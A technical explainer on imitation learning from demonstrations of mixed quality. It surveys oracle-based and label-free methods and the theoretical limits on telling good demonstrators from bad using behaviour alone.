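# Imitation learning from imperfect demonstrations without quality labels: what each method assumes instead

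## Imitation learning, imperfect demonstrations and the oracle

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a person, or another program, attempting it. Each recording, called a demonstration, is the sequence of states the demonstrator met and actions the demonstrator took. The technique suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Someone who can drive a car or move a bottle around an obstacle may not know how to write a numerical reward for doing it well. The survey *Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2022) names ALVINN, a neural network built at Carnegie Mellon University to drive a land vehicle, as one of the earliest well-known examples.

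Classical methods assume that the demonstrator is an expert, but this is seldom true of real recordings. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns basketball from videos of professional games. These games average 14.3 turnovers, and players also make mistakes that nobody counts. Early methods for imperfect data relied on an oracle, an outside judge who marks which demonstrations are good. Later methods have no oracle and need something to replace its labels.

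### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

At each time step *t* an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually discounted as $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning finds a policy with high return by trial and error. In imitation learning the learner never sees the reward.

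The occupancy measure describes how often a policy visits each state-action pair. If $P_t(s)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$, then

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_t(s)\,\pi(a|s).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the values sum to one, so $\rho_\pi$ is a probability distribution. The expected return equals $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, so it depends on the policy only through $\rho_\pi$. Dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by its sum over actions recovers the policy in every state it visits, so two policies with the same occupancy measure are identical in those states. A learner can therefore imitate an expert by matching the expert's occupancy measure.

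### Learning from an expert

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. The recorded states are the inputs, the recorded actions are the correct answers, and the learner fits a policy that gives those actions high probability. The learner doesn't need to interact with the environment during training. The method's weakness is covariate shift, which *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) explains as a mismatch between training and use. The learner trains on states that the expert reached but then acts in states that its own actions produce. A small error takes it to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to err again, and the recordings don't show how to recover.

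Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Because the policy practises in the environment, it can learn to recover from mistakes. The method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, and even then, as Zare and colleagues point out, infinitely many reward functions fit the same policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. One common remedy, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, narrows the choice by preferring the most random policy that still accounts for the demonstrations.

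Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, skips the reward function. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and built an algorithm that looks for such a policy directly. It trains the policy $\pi$ together with a discriminator $D$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert:

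$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, $H$ is the entropy (randomness) of the policy and $\lambda$ is the weight on that entropy. Training alternates between two steps. First, the learner acts in the environment and the discriminator learns to tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. Then a reinforcement-learning step updates the policy, with $\log D$ as the cost, to make its behaviour more like the demonstrations. With an optimal discriminator, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only when the two measures are the same.

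On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon found that GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of expert performance. Behavioural cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts on the true reward had. The framework is still in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several interacting agents, also describes GAIL as matching occupancy measures.

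### What ordinary imitation does with mixed data

Suppose now that only a share α of the data, the optimal proportion, came from the expert. The rest came from worse policies. If $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $\rho_N$ the average of the others, the learner sees samples from

$$\rho' = \alpha\rho_E + (1-\alpha)\rho_N.$$

Nothing in the samples marks which part each came from.

In an example with a single state, the agent can go left for a reward of 1 or right for a reward of 0. The expert always goes left, a poor demonstrator always goes right, and 60% of the recordings are the expert's. Behavioural cloning picks the probability *p* of going left that maximises $0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p)$, which is *p* = 0.6. GAIL with λ = 0 gives the same policy, because the divergence from the data is zero only when the learner also goes left 60% of the time. This policy earns 0.6 on average,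 while the expert earns 1. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits the 60/40 split with a reward only slightly higher for left than for right (the difference is log 1.5, about 0.41), and the resulting policy also goes left 60% of the time.

Taking the most common action works here, but it would fail if the shares were 40/60, and the learner has no access to the shares.

With many states, imperfect demonstrations do more harm in some states than in others. Ho and Ermon describe the valid occupancy measures as the solutions of a set of linear constraints, so a mixture of valid measures is also valid. Some single policy therefore reproduces the mixed data exactly, and an ideal imitator will find it. How bad that policy is in a given state depends on which demonstrators tend to go there. If only failing demonstrators ever drive onto the verge, the policy behaves there exactly as they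 do, even when α is 0.9.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) show the effect experimentally in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*. They trained a close relative of GAIL on demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot, none of them optimal. The policy's return rose at first, then fell, and settled at the average return of the demonstrations.

### Asking an oracle

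The most direct remedy is to have somebody score the data. Wu and colleagues suppose that an oracle can give a confidence score $c(s,a)$, the probability that a state-action pair came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule then turns the mixture back into the expert's distribution:

$$\rho_E(s,a) = \frac{c(s,a)}{\alpha}\,\rho'(s,a).$$

Each recorded pair gets the weight $c/\alpha$, and the mean of the confidence scores is an estimate of $\alpha$. In the one-state example, a move to the left has confidence 1 and weight 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A move to the right has weight 0, so the weighted data contain only moves to the left.

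Since scores are costly, Wu and colleagues had the oracle score only part of the data, and they offered two ways to stretch the scores over the rest. Their two-step method, 2IWIL, first trains a classifier to predict confidence. A scored pair with confidence 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a good example and three tenths of a bad one, and the unscored pairs steady the estimate. GAIL then runs on all the data with the weights $c/\alpha$. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the policy, and IC-GAIL avoids this by leaving the prediction out. It blends the learner's own behaviour with the bad part of the data, in the proportions α and 1−α, and trains the learner until the blend matches the full dataset. The bad part comes from the scored pairs, each with weight 1−*c*:

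$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[\log(1-D)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[(1-c)\log D].$$

The blend can equal the data only if the learner's part equals the expert's. When α is small, the learner's term has little weight and training slows, so Wu and colleagues gave that term a weight of at least 0.7 in all their experiments, although the true α was about a third. This makes the objective inexact, but the method still reached near-optimal policies in four tasks.

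In those experiments, an optimal policy and two half-trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, 20% of which had scores. Both methods beat plain GAIL by a wide margin on most of the simulated robots, and on one of them they still performed well when Wu and colleagues added random noise to the scores. The oracle was a classifier trained beforehand on the demonstration data, not a person, so its errors may not resemble a human annotator's.

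Rankings ask less of the judge, who has only to say which of two demonstrations is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built the method T-REX on such comparisons. It fits a reward function $\hat r$ so that better demonstrations have higher predicted returns. Writing $\hat J(\tau)$ for the sum of $\hat r(s)$ over the states of demonstration τ, and $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ when the judge prefers $\tau_j$, the loss is

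$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\frac{\exp \hat J(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat J(\tau_i)+\exp \hat J(\tau_j)}.$$

If the preferred demonstration has a predicted return of 3 and the other has a predicted return of 1, the fraction is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the two returns are swapped, the pair adds 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but it cannot reproduce any strict preference. Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward then produces the policy.

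The confidence methods of Wu and colleagues are designed to recover the policy of an expert whose demonstrations are mixed into the data, whereas T-REX is designed to infer the demonstrators' goal and achieve it better than any of them did. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 ranked demonstrations for each. The learned policies outscored the best demonstration in seven games but scored zero in the eighth, Hero.

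The rankings in that test came from the true game scores. Brown and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the same videos, and took the majority vote of six labels for each pair. These labels agreed with the true order between 58.6% and 88.1% of the time, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. In the racing game Enduro, where the labels were least accurate, T-REX scored 0.03, while the best demonstration scored 84.

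Ranking every pair becomes laborious as a dataset grows. Twelve demonstrations make 66 pairs, but 200 make 19,900. Zhang and colleagues therefore ranked only 5% of their trajectories, and their method, CAIL, learns the confidence scores from that. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a trial step of imitation on the demonstrations, weighted by the current confidence scores.
2. Check whether the reward function that results puts the few ranked trajectories in the right order.
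3. Shift the confidence scores in the direction that would have reduced the ranking errors.
4. Take the real imitation step with the new scores.

Zhang and colleagues' proof that the ranking errors shrink requires the imitation step and the ranking check to update the policy in roughly the same direction, a condition on the data that nobody can verify in advance. CAIL had the highest average return in all four main tests. Its lead over the nearest rival was statistically significant on a simulated reaching arm and on a real robot arm (p = 0.02), but not on the four-legged robot (p = 0.14) or another simulated arm (p = 0.10). The comparison also put 2IWIL and IC-GAIL at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues made confidence scores for them by spacing the ranked trajectories evenly between 0 and 1, and they concede that such scores are probably inaccurate.

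Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, lowered the demand on the judge further. Their annotator sees two demonstrations and can tell them apart only if one is an expert's and the other is not. The better one then goes into a favoured pool and the worse one into the other pool. Two demonstrations of the same kind go one to each pool at random. Both pools stay impure, but by a known amount:

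$$\rho_+ = (2\alpha-\alpha^2)\rho_E + (1-\alpha)^2\rho_N,\qquad \rho_- = \alpha^2\rho_E + (1-\alpha^2)\rho_N.$$

These are two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$\rho_E = \frac{1+\alpha}{2\alpha}\,\rho_+ - \frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\,\rho_-.$$

When α = 0.6, 84% of the favoured pool is expert data, compared with 36% of the other pool. Subtracting one third of the other pool's distribution from four thirds of the favoured pool's gives exactly the expert distribution.

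The formula needs α. When α is unknown, Cai and colleagues estimate it from how much of one pool the other contains, which works only if neither the expert's behaviour nor the non-experts' contains a share of the other. An expert and a novice who do the same thing half the time may break that condition. On a simulated swimming robot with α at 0.1, their method reached a return of 99 when given α, compared with 75 for GAIL trained on the favoured pool alone and an average of 101 for the expert demonstrations. These tests used a simulated annotator that made no mistakes.

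### What the labels cost, and the complaint about "prior information"

The methods, from confidence scores to vague comparisons, rely on progressively cruder judgements because finer ones are harder for people to supply. A confidence score applies to a single action in a single state, so scoring a fifth of the data takes about 200 judgements for each demonstration of 1,000 steps. Each judgement is a probability, which people find harder to give than a verdict. Zhang and colleagues add that annotators differ in temperament, and that a cautious one may give the same behaviour a lower score than an optimistic one. Comparisons avoid the numbers, but Cai and colleagues argue that a clear preference between demonstrations of similar quality may be expensive or impossible to get. Majority voting multiplies the number of judgements needed, so that 66 pairs with six labels each require 396 judgements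 for one Atari game.

Wu and colleagues point out, however, that judging is often easier than performing. A basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it. Labelling existing demonstrations may therefore take less effort than collecting new expert ones, though it still takes more than using no labels. None of these studies measured the effort involved.

In *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) objected that most existing solutions "heavily rely on the availability of all kinds of prior information", by which they meant scores and rankings from an oracle. They also criticized strong assumptions about the demonstrations. They proposed WGAIL, which computes the demonstrations' weights during GAIL training and which they said works "without any prior".

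That phrase can cover three different claims, and a method may satisfy one without satisfying the others.

A method uses **no labels** if nobody supplies scores, rankings or rewards for the demonstrations. This is easy to check, but a method without labels can still depend on other assumptions. Brown and colleagues ran a version of T-REX that ranked demonstrations by when a learning program had produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. This mostly did about as well as using the true rankings. But when Wang and colleagues gave T-REX rankings by time on data from only two stages of training, the four-legged robot covered a distance of 9, compared with 114 for plain GAIL. D-REX, a successor to T-REX that makes its own rankings by adding noise to a policy, similarly replaces labels with an assumption.

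**No assumptions** would mean that the method works whatever the good and bad demonstrations look like. This is a far stronger requirement, and WGAIL does not meet it. Wang and colleagues explain its success partly by assuming that good demonstrations follow regular patterns while mistakes differ from one another. That assumption is often plausible, but it is still prior information, because the method relies on something about quality beyond the recorded states and actions. Whether any method could work without such an assumption depends on identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would single out one answer.

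**No tuning against the true reward.** This condition holds if nobody used the true score to choose settings, stopping points or runs. Simulators make the score available, so it can easily affect the results. The Atari figures for T-REX come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true game score. Ho and Ermon improved GAIL on the reaching task by changing λ, and they knew it was an improvement because they had the true cost function. A user with only recordings could not have picked the best run or confirmed that the new λ was better in these ways.

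The methods that drop the oracle rest on one or more of these assumptions:

| Assumption in place of the oracle | What has to be true | A case that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Most demonstrations are good | α is above one half, or good behaviour is at least the commonest kind | Novices make most of the recordings |
| Training signals or data statistics track quality | Good behaviour is, for example, more regular than bad | Many people make the same mistake in the same way |
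| Added noise makes behaviour worse | Return falls as random actions replace the policy's own | The demonstrations are already worse than random |
| Errors have a known form | Demonstrators depart from the optimal policy in the way that the model describes | Structured errors meet a model of random noise |
| A small trusted set is available | Someone can vouch for a few demonstrations, and they cover the task | The trusted set leaves out the difficult states |
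| Knowledge of the task can stand in for labels | Some observable fact, such as reaching a goal, goes with quality | A demonstrator reaches the goal by a dangerous route |

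## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal which demonstrations are good

A learner with unlimited recordings of a demonstrator can predict what the demonstrator will do in every state, but may still be unable to tell whether the demonstrator does the task well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that inverse reinforcement learning has this limitation however much data it uses. A version of their argument applies to sorting demonstrations of mixed quality.

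### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person's behaviour using a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which represents everything that turns that want into action, including skill, false beliefs and bad habits. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the person follows the policy $p(R)$. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to infer the pair $(p,R)$. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

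The argument assumes that the observer already knows $\pi$ and the environment perfectly, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data. The theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. A planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives proves this. For example, a driver who clips the kerb at every corner may want to miss it and steer badly, or may want to hit it and steer perfectly, and both explanations predict the same driving.

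Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity even when the demonstrator is optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes much of the rest. When the planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because every reward can also explain the new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

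A cautious learner might give up on finding the reward and look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. The regret of a policy is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return: $\text{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^\pi_R$. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals. For any policy $\pi$ that the learner might adopt,

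$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

Whatever policy a learner derives from behaviour alone, some reward makes its regret at least half the worst regret any policy could have. For example, with one state, two actions A and B, and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2, from taking an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A learner that picks A with probability *q* has an expected regret of 2(1−*q*) if A is the good action and 2*q* if B is. The larger of these is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the learner picks each action with equal probability, which it could do without the demonstrations.

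### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores the reward looks contrived, and one might expect Occam's razor to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three degenerate pairs turn out to be among the simplest of all:

- an indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere
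- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that same reward.

Under the degenerate pairs, the person wants nothing, wants to do exactly what they did, or wants to avoid exactly what they did and fails every time. These pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Any program for a compatible pair also yields π, by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π, and each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to π.

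A realistic account of a person is probably longer because it has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it.

The reversed pair does not need the conjecture. Define −*p* as the planner that does with any reward what *p* does with its negative. Then

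$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

If $(p,R)$ describes someone who pursues a goal imperfectly, $(-p,-R)$ describes someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it so badly that they take the same actions. The two descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so they are nearly equally complex, and preferring the simpler one cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could make the correct pair the simplest by inventing a language in which it is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages in which operations such as negation are short. This seems fair, since designing the special language would require already knowing the correct pair. They also considered measures of simplicity that count running time, but a prior based on these did not single out the correct pair either.

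Their illustration is a hand of poker. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives in this hand. Her reasoning would reveal which is right, but a recording of states and actions does not contain it.

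People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and no amount of observation can supply them.

### From rewards to sorting demonstrations

Imitation does not always need a reward. If every recording comes from one expert, all the compatible pairs agree on the policy, and the learner can copy it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare imitation learning to reduced-form models in economics, which only summarise what people do, whereas structural models infer what people want and have to assume that they choose rationally. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that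 an imitator can use a false account of the expert's preferences if it helps the imitator copy the expert.

With mixed data, the learner has to decide which part to copy. Swapping the expert's distribution $\rho_E$ with the others' $\rho_N$, and the expert's share α with 1−α, leaves the mixture $\rho'$ unchanged. But every confidence score *c* becomes 1−*c*, so the expert's data becomes the data to avoid. The recordings cannot rule out this swap, called inversion, and it can affect even methods that separate the two groups well, such as LEOS-IL.

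If we know α, the expert's share of the recorded moves, we can rule out swapping the expert's behaviour with the others' unless α is one half, but we still can't tell how each behaves. Suppose α is 0.6 and 60% of recorded moves go left. The expert may always go left while the others always go right. Or the expert may go left half the time and the others three quarters of the time, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 is also 0.6.

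Recording who made each demonstration lets the learner estimate a separate policy for each person, but it doesn't show which people are good demonstrators. A policy's expected return under −*R* is the negative of its expected return under *R*, so reversing the sign of the reward reverses the ranking of demonstrators. Ranking them is easier than recovering the full reward, because constants and positive scale factors don't affect the ranking. But it still requires the sign of the reward, which behaviour alone doesn't determine.

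### Three demonstrators and two actions

In a state with two actions, A and B, three demonstrators choose A with frequencies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and there are enough recordings to make these frequencies exact. The learner has to determine which action is right.

Suppose three demonstrators choose action A over action B 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. If their errors may be systematic, either action could be right. If A is right, the demonstrators err 10%, 30% and 40% of the time, and the first is the best. If B is right, perhaps because A is a tempting shortcut that damages the equipment later, they err 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, and the third is the best. Both accounts predict the recorded frequencies exactly, so they have the same likelihood, and more recordings would not distinguish them.

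Now assume that errors are spread evenly. A demonstrator with expertise *e*, between 0 and 1, deliberately takes the right action a fraction *e* of the time and otherwise picks at random between the two. The right action then has probability

$$e+\frac{1-e}{2}=\frac{1+e}{2},$$

which is never below one half.

| Frequency of A | Expertise if A is right | Expertise needed if B is right |
|---|---|---|
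| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The assumption rules out negative expertise, so A must be right. The learner also obtains each demonstrator's exact expertise level. ILEED, which estimates demonstrators' expertise, relies on a similar model of uniform errors.

This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which the recordings can test only weakly. Frequencies of 0.9 and 0.2 would refute it, because it requires everyone to fall on the same side of one half. Frequencies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 are consistent with it, but they are equally consistent with everyone taking the damaging shortcut.

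Choices can also look random because the data omit something the person could see, as in the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey. If B is right whenever a warning light is on, but the light is missing from the data, then demonstrators who saw it on at different rates could produce these frequencies without making any mistakes.

The errors don't need to be evenly spread for the learner to choose A. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied learners that assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means less noise. They proved that such a learner still infers a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes the best action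 most often in every state and gives every other action some probability. The errors can otherwise take any form. Within this setting, the condition is also necessary.

The best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to assume that demonstrators choose the right action more often than any particular wrong one. This excludes the reversed pair, and it is a modest assumption that is plausible for competent people doing familiar tasks. It fails for the shortcut, because everyone's most common action there is the mistake.

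Even when the most common action is the best one, the demonstrations may not reveal which demonstrator is better. Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C. One demonstrator chooses A 60% of the time and B otherwise, and another chooses A 70% of the time and C otherwise. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, the first demonstrator averages 0.96 and the second 0.7. If the values of B and C are swapped, the averages are 0.6 and 0.97. A is the best and most common action in both cases, so a learner can correctly choose A but can't tell from behaviour alone which demonstrator did better.

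Assuming that demonstrators are fully optimal is much more fragile. A demonstrator who mixes A and B can be optimal only if the two are equally good, so all three people in the example would count as optimal. Skalse and Abate showed that this model is not robust to any departure from its assumptions.

### Learning the errors from data

A learner could try to learn the planner itself instead of assuming a form for people's errors. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. The network takes in a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Training adjusts the network and the rewards until the policies match the demonstrations.

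One group of researchers first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar environments. This prevents the learner from explaining the behaviour in each environment with a different way of planning, but it fits a person who consistently minimises a reward of −*R* as well as one who consistently maximises a reward of *R*. They therefore needed a further assumption, and tried two. The first was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which they built in by initially training the network to imitate simulated optimal agents. The second was that the true reward is known for some tasks, so the learner can study the demonstrator's errors there and correct for them elsewhere.

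The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some were short-sighted, some overestimated or underestimated risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the twelve chose with random noise. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan collected.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
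|---|---|
| True rewards known for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Planner learned, no assumption about its quality | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem experimentally. Without the near-optimal start, the learner recovered almost nothing of value, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal. Its planner and reward predicted actions well together, but the reward was useless to any other planner. Anyone choosing between these methods by their accuracy on held-out demonstrations would therefore have picked the one that was worst at recovering the reward.

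The successes are less impressive than they look in the table. Most of the simulated agents were close to optimal, so the experiment favoured the assumption that they were. The neural planner was also inaccurate. On demonstrations from the optimal agent, an exact planner with the correct model reached 98.1%, while the network reached 86.9% even with known rewards. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases, and they recommended combining data with what is already known about human errors.

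Knowing how a demonstrator is biased can help a learner a lot. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole however large the rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger, even though the optimist's behaviour is worse. This benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the 2021 study found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of the bias was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved.

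### Demonstrators who are not too far from optimal

Another approach assumes only that a demonstrator's return is within a distance, specified by a person, of the best possible return, whatever form the errors take. The learner then keeps every reward function under which this is true, and these functions make up the feasible set.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts with one demonstrator known to be optimal and adds others whose returns are at most ξ below the optimum. In its simplest example, the optimal expert takes action $A_1$ and a weaker one takes $A_2$. The optimal expert's choice implies that $r(A_1)\ge r(A_2)$, and the bound on the weaker expert's return implies that $r(A_1)-r(A_2)\le\xi$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first constraint alone leaves half of all possible reward pairs. If ξ is 0.1, the two constraints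 together leave 9.5%.

The same thing happens in larger problems. Let $\zeta(s,a)$ be how much return the expert would lose by taking an action that the expert never takes. The expert's behaviour shows only that ζ is not negative. A weaker demonstrator *i* who does take the action limits it from above:

$$\zeta(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{\xi_i}{d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a|s)},$$

where $\pi_i(a|s)$ is how often the demonstrator takes the action in state *s* and $d_i(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to that state, counted from the starting state that makes it largest. If someone frequently does a thing and still performs well, the thing cannot be very bad. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, ζ could be as high as 100. A demonstrator who always takes the action and is within 5 of the optimum brings this down to 5 or less.

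A weaker demonstrator is therefore most informative when they behave differently from the expert but do nearly as well. A demonstrator who copies the expert adds no information, and neither does one whose performance bound is so loose that any behaviour would meet it. Poiani and colleagues proved that estimating the feasible set with weaker demonstrators takes at least as much data as with the expert alone, and can take much more when the weaker demonstrators' actions are very random.

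This theory reduces the ambiguity about rewards, but somebody has already told the learner who the expert is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop that requirement. Each demonstrator *k* has an occupancy measure $d_k$ and a declared bound $\epsilon_k$, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every bound at once:

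$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r:\ \max_{d}\, r\cdot d - r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k\ \text{ for all } k\Big\}.$$

The maximum runs over all occupancy measures that some policy could produce, and the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

Each new demonstrator can only remove rewards from this set. Kim and colleagues proved that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a share *m* of the time on state-action pairs that nobody else has visited, and has a bound below *m* divided by the number of pairs already visited. With *m* at 0.2 and 100 pairs visited, the bound must be below 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because rewards that sum to 1 are tiny on average when there are many pairs.

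Two other theorems concern how close the remaining rewards come to making the true optimal policy optimal. The first shows that the error is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal policy and their declared bounds are small. The second requires coverage, meaning that every seriously wrong reward would violate at least one demonstrator's declared bound. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal, but the declared bounds must be nearly tight, since a loose bound rules out very few rewards.

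Kim and colleagues showed the coverage result on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the true optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the reward to what the demonstrators usually do, and they usually ignored the portals.

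The bounds on each demonstrator's suboptimality must come from outside the data, and each one is a coarse quality label for the demonstrator as a whole. Poiani and colleagues treat the bounds as known, and Kim and colleagues' guarantees require that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues list the need for bounds as a limitation. If the bounds are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. This is only a partial remedy, because measuring performance on the task requires knowing the reward.

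Correct bounds do not rule out inversion either. If B is worth 1 and A is worth 0, the true shortfalls of the three demonstrators above are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Even with exactly these values as the bounds, the feasible set still contains the reversed reward, under which A is worth 1 and the shortfalls are only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. It also contains the reward that values both actions equally, which fits any behaviour.

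To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the one that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse. When there is no natural baseline, they suggest a random policy. The average demonstrator here chooses A 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a random policy, so the method would select the reward that favours A. That reward is wrong in this case, and the error comes from assuming that the demonstrators do better than chance, not from the bounds.

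### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Any assumption that restores identifiability may be false. Skalse and Abate argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A learner can still use a slightly wrong model if the resulting reward is also only slightly wrong.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where one is in effect the reverse of the other. They showed that, for any behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can shift the inferred reward by a distance arbitrarily close to 1. This includes Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy models.

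When a demonstrator chooses between two actions, A and B, a Boltzmann learner concludes that A is better if the demonstrator chooses it 51% of the time, and that B is better if that falls to 49%. A small bias or a modest sampling error is enough to reverse the conclusion. The same bias or error would not reverse it if the demonstrator chose A 90% of the time, so this is a worst-case result, which matters most when demonstrators are nearly indifferent or barely competent.

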